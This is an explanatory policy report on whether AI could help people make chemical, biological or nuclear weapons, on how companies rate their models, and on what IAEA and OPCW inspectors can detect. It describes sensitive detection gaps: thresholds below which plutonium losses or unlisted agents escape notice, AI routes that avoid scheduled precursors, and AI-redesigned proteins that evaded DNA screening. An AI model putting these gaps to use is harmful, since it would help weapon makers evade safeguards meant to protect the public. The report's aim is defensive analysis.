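AI companies test their own models before release, and some have set thresholds at which they add safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

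In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found it only modestly different from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and saw no improvement in several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic had also reworded CB-2. The old text described help to expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new text requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development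 of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a capable team without replacing its best scientist.

OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company expected its upcoming models to reach that level. A month later, OpenAI applied the label to ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks online for its user. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the tool could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It has treated its leading models the same way since.

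In these self-assessments, each company sets its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to find little risk, although a high rating can also advertise the model's power. The judgements are still useful because the companies can test models with the safeguards removed and can see results they do not publish. But a precautionary rating is a decision about safeguards and should not count as proof that a novice could make a weapon.

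### Nuclear weapons

Much less is public about nuclear weapons. Companies often group their tests as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but most of the published work concerns biology. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, centred on biological risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. It has not published detailed results, because a list of the questions a model answered well could help someone build a bomb.

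Even very good advice would leave a bomb maker without the material. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so 25 kilograms requires at least

25 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 3,600 kilograms

of natural uranium, and more in practice because no plant recovers all of it. Separating it takes an industrial enrichment plant with specialised machines that many governments control as exports. The other route, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant to process its used fuel.

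Scarce material limits how much AI can help someone make these weapons. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group has a 20 per cent chance of producing a workable design and a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the material, so its chance of doing both is 1 in 5,000. If AI raises the first figure to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 1 in 1,250, four times what it was. Even perfect design advice could not raise it above 1 in 1,000 unless AI also helped the group get the material.

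AI advice could matter more to a government that already has a nuclear industry. Its engineers might use AI to improve a centrifuge or solve a manufacturing problem, shortening the time between deciding to build a bomb and finishing it. Public uplift studies do not measure this, because their participants are individuals without a state's factories.

### Who gains most

AI probably helps complete novices most with reading, planning and solving problems on paper. It helps them less in the laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025. Biology is the greatest concern because a biological agent can reproduce, so its maker does not need a large stock of rare material. The maker could also order some of the necessary DNA from a company, unless the company screens and refuses the order.

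People with scientific training may gain more from AI than novices, because they already know how to work in a laboratory and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Such work can also have an innocent purpose, so the case does not prove that anyone was making a weapon. But it suggests that tests on beginners may miss the users who matter most. A small trained group could benefit from faster planning, while a state with its own weapons scientists would have more use for help with novel agents.

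The conclusions about novices come from published trials, though only one large trial took place in a laboratory. The view that AI helps trained people more than novices is based mainly on reasoning and on AI companies' private tests. A laboratory trial that gave current models to biology graduates would test that view better than another set of exam questions.

The balance could also change even if the models' advice doesn't improve. The OPCW experts expect automated laboratories, some of which customers can run remotely, to reduce the need for practical skill.

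## What inspectors can detect when the design is done on a computer

A person who designs a weapon on a computer may produce nothing that an inspector can weigh, sample or photograph. Inspectors have something to find only when somebody starts buying ingredients and making the weapon. Their chances of detecting it then depend on how good the physical chokepoints are.

A chokepoint works best when the maker has no substitute for it and few other people have a reason to own it. Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting both conditions, because every one built so far has contained highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Chemists can often make a toxic substance in several ways, from ingredients that factories also use for plastics or pesticides. A biological weapon can start from a tiny amount of living material, which its maker can grow in the same kind of tank that a vaccine company uses.

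### Accounting for nuclear material

"Significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Agency's 2022 safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which a bomb maker would have to enrich further. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

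Nuclear inspectors concentrate on material because, as Baker explains, getting it is the hardest step, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track. The IAEA estimates that a government that had already built and tested the rest of the bomb could turn plutonium metal into finished components in 7 to 10 days, and the plutonium in used reactor fuel in one to three months. AI that helped with the rest of the bomb would not change these estimates, because the IAEA assumes that work is already done. AI could matter more if it helped a state build a secret enrichment plant.

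To check that nobody has removed material, inspectors use a calculation much like a shop's stocktaking:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

When nuclear material comes in separate items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded amount and the amount found should be zero. A reprocessing plant is harder to check because it dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to recover the plutonium. Its staff have to measure liquids, powders and scrap, so the difference is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything.

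A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to *Engineering specificity* (Bourgeois, 2000). The IAEA expects measurements at such a plant to have an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms of plutonium. This uncertainty is a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results scatter around the true value.

Inspectors have to decide how much missing plutonium should raise an alarm. If they want false alarms in no more than 5 per cent of honest years, they must set the level at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. But if someone steals exactly 132 kilograms, measurement errors will hide the theft about half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger:

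2 × 1.65 × 80 = 264 kilograms.

This is 33 significant quantities. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a similar 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who arrived at 246 kilograms for Japan's Rokkasho plant. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within a month.

Taking stock more often would help. With a monthly count, about 667 kilograms would pass through the plant between counts, and the same method puts the smallest detectable loss at about 22 kilograms. That is still almost three significant quantities, even if inspectors could measure the stock inside the plant perfectly.

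Some plants have lost track of plutonium for long periods. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel factory where about 69 kilograms had gone unaccounted for by 1994, largely because powder had stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had cut the figure to less than 10 kilograms. At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The accounting staff found the first sign of the leak before any safety instrument did, but only after eight months.

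Seals, cameras and radiation detectors make up for some of this weakness. After inspectors measure the contents of a container, they close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it since. On the next visit they can check the seal instead of measuring everything again. Cameras record activity between visits, and radiation detectors can register nuclear material passing through a gateway. A thief at the plant in the example would have to get past these devices as well as hide the loss in the accounts. A broken seal does not prove theft, because a worker may have damaged it by accident, so inspectors have to measure the material again.

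A dishonest operator might use AI to keep false records consistent, or to plan thefts small enough to stay within the expected error, but the plutonium would still have to leave the building. Inspectors are much less likely to notice a plant that the government has never declared, because they have no seals or cameras there. They missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme for this reason, and Baker found that inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies when looking for such sites.

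### Chemicals on and off the Schedules

The OPCW cannot account for all dangerous material, because industry uses toxic chemicals and their precursors in very large quantities. The Schedules therefore sort chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much peaceful industry needs them. Companies report what they make or use to their governments, which send declarations to the OPCW every year. The amounts declared determine which sites inspectors may visit routinely.

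| Type of chemical | Examples | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close relatives, with little peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | More than 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for work on protection | Any declared production site |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard | More than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
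| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses on a large scale | Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many plastics ingredients and medicines | More than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes |

Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for a site with Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. They tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples and analyze them with instruments that identify a chemical by comparing its pattern with a library of known ones, which might not include a new molecule. To protect trade secrets, inspectors can set the instruments to report only chemicals that matter to the Convention.

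Suppose a small plant follows an AI design and makes 50 kilograms a year of a new nerve agent that contains phosphorus. If the agent is on no Schedule, the rules for industry treat it like any other organic chemical, and the plant's output is one six-hundredth of the 30 tonnes that would require a declaration. The ban would still apply, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit. According to the OPCW's expert group, thousands of chemicals that resemble known agents could be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls.

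Inspectors might still notice the ingredients, because the Schedules also cover many precursors. AI can weaken this check through retrosynthesis, in which software works backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and suggests ways to combine them. Some of those routes could avoid every precursor on the Schedules. An article in Modern Diplomacy argues that AI could find routes that use ordinary laboratory chemicals and so make existing controls insufficient. The article is right that no list of ingredients can cover every route, but it overstates what a suggested route can do, since the route may produce very little of the agent or fail altogether. National export controls also cover some ingredients missing from the Schedules.

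### Living agents and DNA orders

Accounting by weight does not work for living agents, because they reproduce. Bacteria that double every 30 minutes double 20 times in ten hours, which multiplies their mass by

2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

With enough food and space, a milligram of microbes grows into a kilogram overnight. A laboratory could give a milligram to a weapons programme, regrow its stock and pass an inventory check the next morning. Counting the vials in a freezer would not help much, since a thief needs only a little from one vial and can leave the number of vials unchanged. Many dangerous microbes also occur in soil or sick animals, so a weapon maker may not have to steal from a laboratory.

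National inspectors therefore rely largely on a laboratory's records. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes how inspectors compare inventories, access logs and equipment records that laboratories keep in different systems and formats. This is slow and depends on knowing the particular laboratory. Inspectors visit only occasionally, and several national regulators postponed many visits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspectors also cannot use a log of who entered a laboratory to detect a design that someone made at home.

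DNA is a better chokepoint for biological agents designed with AI. A computer can propose a genetic sequence, but someone has to turn it into a molecule, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. The company's software compares the ordered sequence, and the proteins it would produce, with sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order and checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The company can then ask for more information, refuse the order or alert the authorities. Many companies screen orders this way voluntarily, and none of the weapons treaties mentions the practice.

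In October 2025, *Science* published a test of such screening by Microsoft researchers and partners, including DNA companies and developers of screening software. AI tools can change a protein's building blocks while keeping its predicted shape much the same. The researchers used openly available tools to produce more than 70,000 such variants of 72 harmful proteins. They then tested four screening programs on the corresponding DNA sequences, and some of the programs missed many of them.

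The team warned companies and officials before publishing, and developers updated their programs. On average, the updated programs detected about 97 per cent of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so the test could not show how many would have been harmful, because a redesigned protein can keep its predicted shape and still fail to work.

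The repair is encouraging because developers managed it in months, far faster than governments could amend a treaty. But it covers only orders placed with companies that use the improved software. A buyer could look for a company that does no screening, and laboratories can make short pieces of DNA themselves on desktop machines. Better design models might also produce a harmful protein that resembles nothing in the database. To catch it, the software would have to predict what the protein does.

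### Laboratories that customers run from a distance

The person who plans an experiment usually carries it out or works near the people who do. A cloud laboratory separates the planning from the physical work. The customer enters instructions on a website, robots at the company's premises mix the chemicals and run the tests, and the company sends back the results. The OPCW's expert group cites research by RAND, an American research organisation, that identified 15 organisations with such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses each result to choose the next experiment, so the customer may need to do little more than set a goal.

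Officials who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of a weapons project that used a cloud laboratory. The company running the laboratory buys ingredients for many customers, while the person with the plan may buy none. The designer and the robots could also be in different countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each state declare relevant activities on its own territory, so the designer's government might have nothing to report. The company's government might not either, because experiments generally use amounts far below the industrial thresholds.

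A company that runs a cloud laboratory can keep a complete digital record of what each customer asked for and what the robots did, which few ordinary laboratories have. It can also check customers' identities and refuse suspicious instructions, as a DNA company can. Cloud laboratories therefore create a new risk but could also help stop misuse. They are useful to investigators only if the company keeps good records and is willing to share them. A government that ran an automated laboratory for its own weapons programme would do neither. For now, these laboratories are better suited to searching for an agent than to producing it in military quantities.

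### Controlling the making or watching the design

People often argue that governments can address the risk of AI-enabled weapons by controlling production, because someone must still make whatever the computer designs. Others reply that AI moves the decisive step to where inspectors can't see it. The Modern Diplomacy article takes this view, arguing that AI shifts the risk from physical capabilities to algorithms, data and models, and that people can do this design work anywhere.

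Even before AI, inspectors had little access to design work, because a chemist using a notebook was almost as hard to observe as one using a laptop. Moving design onto a computer therefore matters most where the difficulty of design used to hold weapon makers back, or where inspectors rely on a list of known designs.

Controlling production remains the better approach for nuclear weapons, where material is the main obstacle, despite accounting errors and the danger of secret plants. It also works reasonably well against a large chemical weapons programme, which needs tonnes of ingredients, a plant and somewhere to fill the munitions.

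The case is weaker for small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo knew in principle how to make sarin, and it had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built plant. It still produced an impure agent, which its members released from plastic bags on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The cult's failures support the view that making a weapon is harder than designing one. But it bought its ingredients through front companies, so controls on production failed even though AI played no part.

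AI can also help with production. According to the OPCW's expert group, software can now supply some of the know-how that chemists used to gain only through practice. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices suggests that this help has limits, but controls on production still cannot depend on makers' skills staying the same.

New chemical and biological agents are the strongest reason to pay attention to design, because the Schedules and DNA databases depend on knowing beforehand what to look for. But monitoring design directly would be very difficult. Inspectors may be able to monitor the training of the largest models by tracking AI chips, but Collaborations Pharmaceuticals generated its toxic molecules on an old Mac. Anyone can run open-source chemistry tools on their own computer, where no company sees their queries.

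A secret programme may leave other traces. Baker gives the example of Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor was destroyed. AI might help a government keep its explanations consistent, but the government would still need someone to supply the goods.

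Controlling production is therefore still the more practical approach, but for chemistry and biology it has to rely less on lists of known agents. A company that screens orders could also ask what a new molecule or protein is likely to do, who wants it and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Much of the evidence would then be in the records of DNA companies and cloud laboratories. OPCW inspectors have no general right to search those records, and the BWC has no inspectors.

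## The IAEA: its work on AI and its capacity for more

The IAEA has the largest inspectorate of the three regimes. Several of its projects concern AI. They give inspectors new tools, protect AI software in nuclear plants or promote nuclear power for data centres, but none involves checking what AI companies build.

### Tools for inspectors

In January 2025 the Agency's Department of Safeguards invited 30 outside experts to Vienna for a three-day workshop. The IAEA's summary of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, reports that AI already saves time by picking out relevant items from the mass of public information that analysts read and by helping inspectors review surveillance footage.

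The workshop also produced ideas for future work. A model that handles both pictures and text might detect unexpected movements of nuclear material, or let an analyst search an image archive by typing a description. Software could warn technicians that a surveillance camera was developing a fault. The Department could write its own tests for programs that analyze satellite images, because a program that does well on ordinary photographs may do badly on images of the sites inspectors care about.

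Language models sometimes give plausible answers that are completely wrong, and the summary treats this as an unavoidable feature of current technology. One partial remedy is to have the program first find passages in the Agency's own documents and cite them so that an analyst can check the answer, though it may still find the wrong passage. Small models made for one task can be more reliable and need less computing power, which matters because the Agency lists its IT infrastructure and resources among the constraints. Inspectors also cannot simply paste their data into a commercial chatbot, because they hold confidential information about many countries.

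The IAEA rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. This is sensible, because a finding against a state can lead to sanctions, and the accused government will demand to know how the Agency reached it.

The workshop came closest to addressing the risk of AI-enabled weapons when it noted that people may use AI in enrichment and reprocessing, the two most sensitive steps in producing nuclear material. It proposed cooperation between policymakers and industry in response, but did not suggest that inspectors should examine AI models.

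### Nuclear plants and data centres

The IAEA also wants to protect the AI that nuclear operators use. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* describes a research project on computer security. Institutes in member states had until 30 November 2025 to submit proposals. Participants will look for weaknesses in AI systems, develop protections and train staff. For example, an intruder who altered a monitoring program's training data might cause it to miss a warning sign. Other industries could use the results, but the project itself concerns nuclear technology.

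In December 2025 the Agency held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy, whose subjects included how reactors could supply electricity to data centres. Director General Rafael Grossi signed an agreement there with Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up whose software searches nuclear documents. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company may use IAEA data to refine its models, and that the partners want to make the Agency's unclassified publications easier to search. The reported terms do not provide for IAEA staff to test the models for danger.

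Grossi again discussed electricity for data centres when he opened the General Conference in September 2026, according to Global Issues. The conference failed to agree on its usual resolutions, so it gave the Agency no instructions on AI.

The IAEA could face a conflict of interest if its members asked it to inspect data centres, because it promotes reactors that AI companies might buy. An inspector who stops a training run may lose the nuclear industry a customer. The Agency already both promotes and inspects nuclear energy, so the conflict would be familiar, but it is still a reason to keep promotion and inspection in separate departments.

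### Grossi's doubts about an "IAEA for AI"

Grossi does not want this role for the IAEA. On 7 July 2026 he told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and he asked how anyone could lump it all together and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and thought it very important to work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees. As an example, he cited the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

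He gave a similar answer that month at a debate for candidates to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him as saying that the "diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult. He proposed a platform on which participants would write rules of behaviour together without stifling innovation.

In April he had sounded a little more open to a new body. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series* (2026), he praised specialised organisations such as those for civil aviation and shipping, which have a clear task and provide a service no country can provide alone. He said there was demand for more of them and mentioned AI, though he called that a bigger debate. His remarks are consistent if he would accept a body that sets common rules but doubts that such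 a body could carry out inspections.

His point about diffuse development is convincing for small models and published weights, but weaker for the largest training runs, because few companies can afford them. The comparison with Rosatom also leaves out the signed government agreements that allow IAEA inspectors to enter nuclear plants. A company can withdraw its goodwill more easily than a government can withdraw from such an agreement.

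Accascina (2026) argues in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that because IAEA staff go inside the places that handle nuclear material, people in countries without a nuclear programme receive an assurance that those countries could not produce for themselves. AI has no equivalent of this benefit. The nuclear assurance required treaties, and the leading AI countries have not offered one for AI.

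Grossi's opinion does not bind the IAEA's members, and he may have had reasons to be cautious as a candidate for Secretary-General. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, and one of them, the United States, opposes a global regulator for AI. *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (Wagenheim, 2026) reports that on 30 November seven Council members encouraged Grossi's candidacy and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged it. The Council had still not agreed on anyone by 4 December, according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (ABC News, 2026). If Grossi left the IAEA, his successor might be more open to the idea but would have the same Statute and budget.

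### Money and people

The Agency's safeguards cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. With €171.4 million for verification in 2026, the average is

€171.4 million ÷ 1,300 ≈ €132,000

for each place, and each of the 275 or so inspectors in the core group has almost five places to cover. A large reprocessing plant takes far more than its share, while a small research reactor may need only an occasional visit. Even so, the averages leave little room for a second industry. The Agency is already short of staff, and the nuclear work itself is likely to grow. According to Global Issues, revised estimates suggest that the world's nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060.

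Published staff totals do not show how many people at the IAEA specialise in AI. The presence of 30 visitors at the workshop is weak evidence of a shortage of specialists, since such events are held to hear from outsiders. The visitors' advice to begin with small projects and simple models is better evidence of what the Department can manage. Five governments, including Germany and the United Kingdom, helped to pay for the workshop.

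The Agency can also run short of cash if members pay late, even when they have approved its budget. The United States alone is due to pay about a quarter of the regular budget, or roughly €110 million a year. For now its relationship with the Agency seems good. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Trump administration had sorted international organisations into three groups and placed his among those it liked. The administration might change its mind if the Agency began overseeing American AI companies.

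### North Korea

An AI inspectorate would have to deal with governments that refuse to cooperate, and the IAEA has more experience of this than any other organisation. The first major case was North Korea, whose safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples from the laboratory at Yongbyon where North Korea had separated plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio between the two shows when chemists last purified the material. The samples pointed to several rounds of purification in different years. North Korea's account was therefore false, although inspectors could not work out how much plutonium it had hidden.

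American satellite pictures showed two nearby sites that appeared to store the waste. North Korea said they were military and refused to let anyone in. In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection, which allows the Agency to ask for access beyond its routine visits, and the Board backed him. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council, with China abstaining, called on the country to honour its agreement but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium plants, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze but never established how much plutonium the country had made before it. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and announced the following month that it was leaving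 the treaty at once. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, even though the inspectors had found its deception within months of their first visit.

### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. The following April, the United States told the Agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Syria allowed inspectors to visit only once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions and refused further access to the site and to three others that might have been connected with it.

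The Agency did not demand a special inspection in Syria, although it had demanded one in North Korea. It concluded in May 2011, from the visit, satellite images and purchase records, that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed any action by the Council, and it took none.

The case progressed again only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors in. By September 2026, according to Global Issues, Grossi was citing the work on Syria's compliance as proof that the Agency can move a problem into "the column of normalcy". The Agency deserves credit for keeping the file open and knowing where to look, but it gained access because a civil war had removed the obstructing government, and no inspectorate can plan on that happening.

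### Iran through 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by repeatedly failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Agency's latest report on Iran, dated 13 November 2026, gives this explanation. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, has published a Persian text of the report.

On the same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

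Iran then passed a law that suspended cooperation. Grossi replied, in a statement published by the IAEA (2025), that a national law may create duties within a country but not for the Agency, and that the safeguards agreement remained in force. He was right in law, but this made little practical difference. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed new procedures in Cairo on 9 September. That month Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, though Russia and China rejected the move. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared that the Cairo agreement had ended.

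A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that put the IAEA in charge of supervising its nuclear provisions. Grossi responded, "In order to supervise, we need to inspect" (Tastan Sevinc, 2026). He said inspectors first had to reach the enriched uranium and check their seals.

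They had not done so five months later. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

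The missing uranium is a large amount. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the Agency's estimate for 13 June 2025 as 440.9 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The uranium-235 in it comes to at most

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kilograms,

or more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The Agency aims to notice the loss of even one such quantity within about a month, but it has had no sight of this stock for almost 18 months.

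Libnanews rightly warns that none of this proves Iran has diverted any uranium. But the Agency has lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of visits, seals and camera records that lets inspectors trust an earlier measurement. To restore it, inspectors will have to find the uranium, some of which may lie under rubble, and measure it again.

In all three countries the Agency could tell other governments that something was wrong, or at least that it could no longer vouch for a country, but it could not force a government to admit inspectors. The Security Council might have applied pressure, but its permanent members disagreed about Syria and were slow to act against North Korea. For AI, the countries most worth inspecting would include the United States and China, which both hold vetoes on the Council.

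### Skills that would carry over to AI

The IAEA's most useful skill for AI may be negotiating access. Director General Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that he spent five or six months persuading Russia and Ukraine to accept a permanent team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops occupy. The team arrived in September 2022 and was still there in April 2026, after about 35 changes of staff. He did not seek a special session of the Board first, because he thought he would still be waiting for its approval. Grossi is a candidate for higher office and has reason to present his role favourably, but the team's presence is a fact. It shows how much a Director General can do within the existing mandate when both sides consent.

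The Agency also knows how to protect evidence. Its inspectors can seal equipment, track samples from the site to the laboratory, and compare a government's declaration with satellite images and trade records. They do this in commercial plants whose owners have confidential information to protect. Much of this would help confirm that declared AI chips were still in the right building, but inspectors would need new methods to learn what the chips were computing.

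Judging an AI model would be further from the IAEA's current work. Grossi told reporters in Tokyo that the Agency verifies facts and does not assess intentions, according to Tastan Sevinc. The mass of a uranium cylinder is such a fact, and two competent teams will get nearly the same figure. Two teams testing an AI model may disagree because one asks better questions or gives the model better tools. The Agency would have to recruit machine-learning engineers, buy secure computers and develop tests that governments accept. It would compete for the engineers with companies that pay far more than the UN salary scale.

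Even tests for nuclear knowledge would be difficult. Testers must recognise a correct answer to find out whether a model can help someone design a bomb, and governments keep those answers secret. The IAEA recruits from countries with and without nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids the nuclear powers it recognises to help other countries make them. When the Agency investigated Iraq's weapons work after 1991, it relied on specialists from the nuclear-armed states. It could do so again for AI models, but the United States and China would then have some control over tests of their own companies' products. The Agency would have to find experts on chemical and biological weapons elsewhere.

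## The OPCW: its expert report on AI and what it could enforce

The OPCW has chemical weapons specialists, which the IAEA lacks, and it has looked more closely than the IAEA at how AI could help someone make the weapons in its remit. In principle, its inspectors can go to any site in a State Party, including a computer centre, if another State Party requests a challenge inspection, but none has done so in almost 30 years.

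### From Rabat to the expert report

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, has followed AI for more than a decade, but the OPCW has done most of its work on the subject since 2024. That April, the Director-General met outside specialists, including some from IBM and Google DeepMind, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI. In October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 190 participants came from 46 States Parties, about a quarter of the membership.

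The OPCW also launched an AI Research Challenge in 2024 to find uses for AI in its own work. It selected four projects on identifying chemicals and on forensics, which includes working out where a substance came from, according to its *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). Such projects may help investigators after an attack, but they do not address how to control AI models. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) said the EU had helped pay for the work and was still looking forward to the final report.

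In January 2025 a temporary working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board began a one-year study of AI. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted one of the three main meetings. Governments that disagree about regulating AI were willing to support the same study, partly because the group was only giving scientific advice.

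### The sixteen recommendations

The group published its report in March 2026. Its 16 recommendations cover six kinds of work.

| Function | Number | What the OPCW would do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the technology | 2 | Reassess AI regularly and follow the growth of automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 3 | List and contact suppliers of chemical-design software; build links with AI developers, journals and international bodies |
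| Indicators of misuse | 1 | Draw up warning signs for national authorities |
| Declarations and detection | 3 | Use AI to read declarations, find anomalies and identify chemicals |
| Staff, training and internal tools | 5 | Hire AI specialists, train inspectors in simulations, build a secure chatbot and search for possible new agents |
| Help for states | 2 | Run courses and pair countries that have more and less experience of AI |

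Eight of the 16 concern the OPCW's own use of AI in declarations, detection, training and office work. The two on helping states are also largely about using AI well, so ten have little to do with restraining anyone else.

The OPCW has good reason to start using AI on declarations. About 90 states submit them, nearly a third in non-standard formats that staff have to type in by hand. Some are handwritten, and they range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The OPCW experts propose a system that would read and translate the documents and put the figures into a searchable database, with a person checking each record. Staff could then find where one country's declared exports of a chemical do not match another's declared imports. This would catch careless reporting and perhaps some diversion, but probably not an agent that is not listed in the Schedules.

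The most ambitious recommendation, which would help with such an agent, is that staff explore AI tools to map the chemicals resembling known agents, predict the signals they would produce in a detector, and find ways of making agents from ingredients outside the Schedules. The results would show inspectors where the Schedules have gaps, but they would also help anyone who wanted to exploit those gaps, so the OPCW would have to keep the results secure. A government that proposed adding one of the chemicals to the Schedules would have to reveal part of what the staff had found.

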